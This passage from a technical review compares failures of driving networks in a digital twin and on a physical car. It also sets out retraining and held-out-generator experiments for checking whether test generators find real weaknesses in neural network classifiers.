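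They also compared failures directly, in 642 one-lap runs on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of it. In 570 runs, they altered the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and brightness changes, each at five strengths. In the other 72, they added a pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way.

| Condition | Runs per environment | Failures, twin | Failures, physical car |
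|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, Dave-2 | 95 | 57 | 66 |
| Altered images, Chauffeur | 95 | 63 | 68 |
| Altered images, Epoch | 95 | 77 | 72 |
| Attack pattern, all three | 36 | 32 | 22 |

The totals for altered images are similar, but the failures were more serious on the physical car. It left the track without recovering in 191 of these runs, compared with 152 in the twin. Results for individual conditions can also differ more than the totals. Changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation made Dave-2 fail in 14 of 15 runs on the physical car but only 8 of 15 in the twin.

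The attack results differed in the other direction, with Chauffeur failing in 8 of 12 attacks in the twin and in none on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images makes the attack less effective. A boundary that depends on a precise pattern of pixel values seems less likely to carry over than one that depends on a change such as blur.

However, the twin and the physical car used separately trained networks. Since retraining alone moves a network's boundaries, some of the differences could come from the networks rather than the environments. Running the same network in both would isolate the effect of the environment. Both environments also used the same track, so the experiment does not test whether failures on particular road shapes carry over to a physical car.

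### Retraining on one generator's failures

Retraining can show whether the same repair fixes failures from two generators. A tester would retrain the network on failures from generator A, then test it on failures that generator B found in the original network. If the retrained network gets most of B's inputs right, the two sets of failures probably have something in common.

Zohdinasab's retraining experiment used one tool to generate both the training and the test inputs, so the networks could have learned to handle that tool's style of image. Neither the comparison of the four generators nor the simulator studies tested a network on one tool's failures after retraining it on another's.

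The experiment would need a control, because retraining on any altered images might help. Suppose retraining on A's failures fixes 60% of B's failures, but retraining on an equal number of A's images that the network already classified correctly fixes 50%. Most of the improvement would then come from training on more of A's images, not from repairing a shared weakness. The control images should have the same mix of correct labels as the failures.

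The tester should also run B's search again on the retrained network, because B's saved inputs can pass after only a small shift in the boundary.

### What agreement and disagreement would mean

If a tool that bends pen strokes and one that searches a latent space both find that a classifier misreads thin, broken fives, the most likely cause is the classifier itself. The tools alter images in unrelated ways, so they are unlikely to create the same pattern by accident. This reasoning is weaker when the tools have more in common, as DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS do.

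Even quite different tools can both report failures that are not errors by the network if they give every generated image the label of its seed.

Disagreement between generators is harder to interpret. In the pedestrian example, generator B finds nothing because it makes only daylight photographs, so its result does not cast doubt on the failures A found in the dark. If a network classifies a legible 5 as a 6, that is an error even if no other generator can produce the image. But disagreement can undermine a more general conclusion, such as that the network has trouble with all thin, broken fives.

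Sometimes a failure comes from the generator. DeepJanus converts each digit into curves and then back into pixels, which could leave slightly unusual edges. A tester can check for this by converting the seeds and changing nothing else. If the network misreads 1% of the original seeds and 15% of the converted ones, the conversion causes many of the failures. Every generator that rebuilds its inputs should pass this check before anyone interprets its boundary.

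### A test with a held-out generator

The best way to test whether a boundary belongs to the network is to predict the failures of inputs from a generator that played no part in finding it. For a digit classifier, this could work as follows:

1. Run generator A and record which cells of a feature map contain many failures and which contain few.
2. Choose a generator B that changes images in a different way and starts from different seeds.
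3. Have B make images for both groups of cells without using the network's output, so that B does not search for failures itself.
4. Ask people to label the images, and remove those that are invalid or have no clear answer.
5. Run the network on the rest and compare its failure rates in the two groups.
6. Swap A and B and repeat.

The table shows some possible results with 200 usable images per group.

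| B's failure rate where A found many failures | B's failure rate where A found few | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | The features predict failure for both generators |
| 5% | 5% | A's failures depend on something the features do not measure |
| 60% | 60% | B's images are hard for the network whatever their features |
| B cannot make such images | 5% | The test says nothing about A's failures |

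With 200 images, the 95% intervals are about 53% to 67% for a rate of 60% and 3% to 9% for a rate of 5%, so this test could easily detect the difference in the first row. Detecting smaller differences would take more images.

The right comparison is between B's failure rate where A found many failures and B's rate where A found few. Comparing B with A would be misleading because A's search inflates its own failure rates. If B's rate is 20% in the first group and 2% in the second, the features still predict failure well, even if A's rate was far higher.

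If B's rates are the same in both groups, the tester can then match individual images. If B is a latent-space generator with an encoder, this means encoding each of A's failing images and decoding the result. If the network still fails on most of the matches, A's failures reflect real weaknesses but the map has the wrong axes. If the network classifies the matches correctly, the tester has to check what the matching removed. For example, B's generative model may have filled in a gap in the stroke, which would explain why the network now succeeds without showing that A's failure was an artefact.

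The same design would work for driving. Sorokin and colleagues already keep one simulator out of the search, so the main additions would be rerunning roads that passed and generating some roads differently, for example by copying the shapes of real ones.
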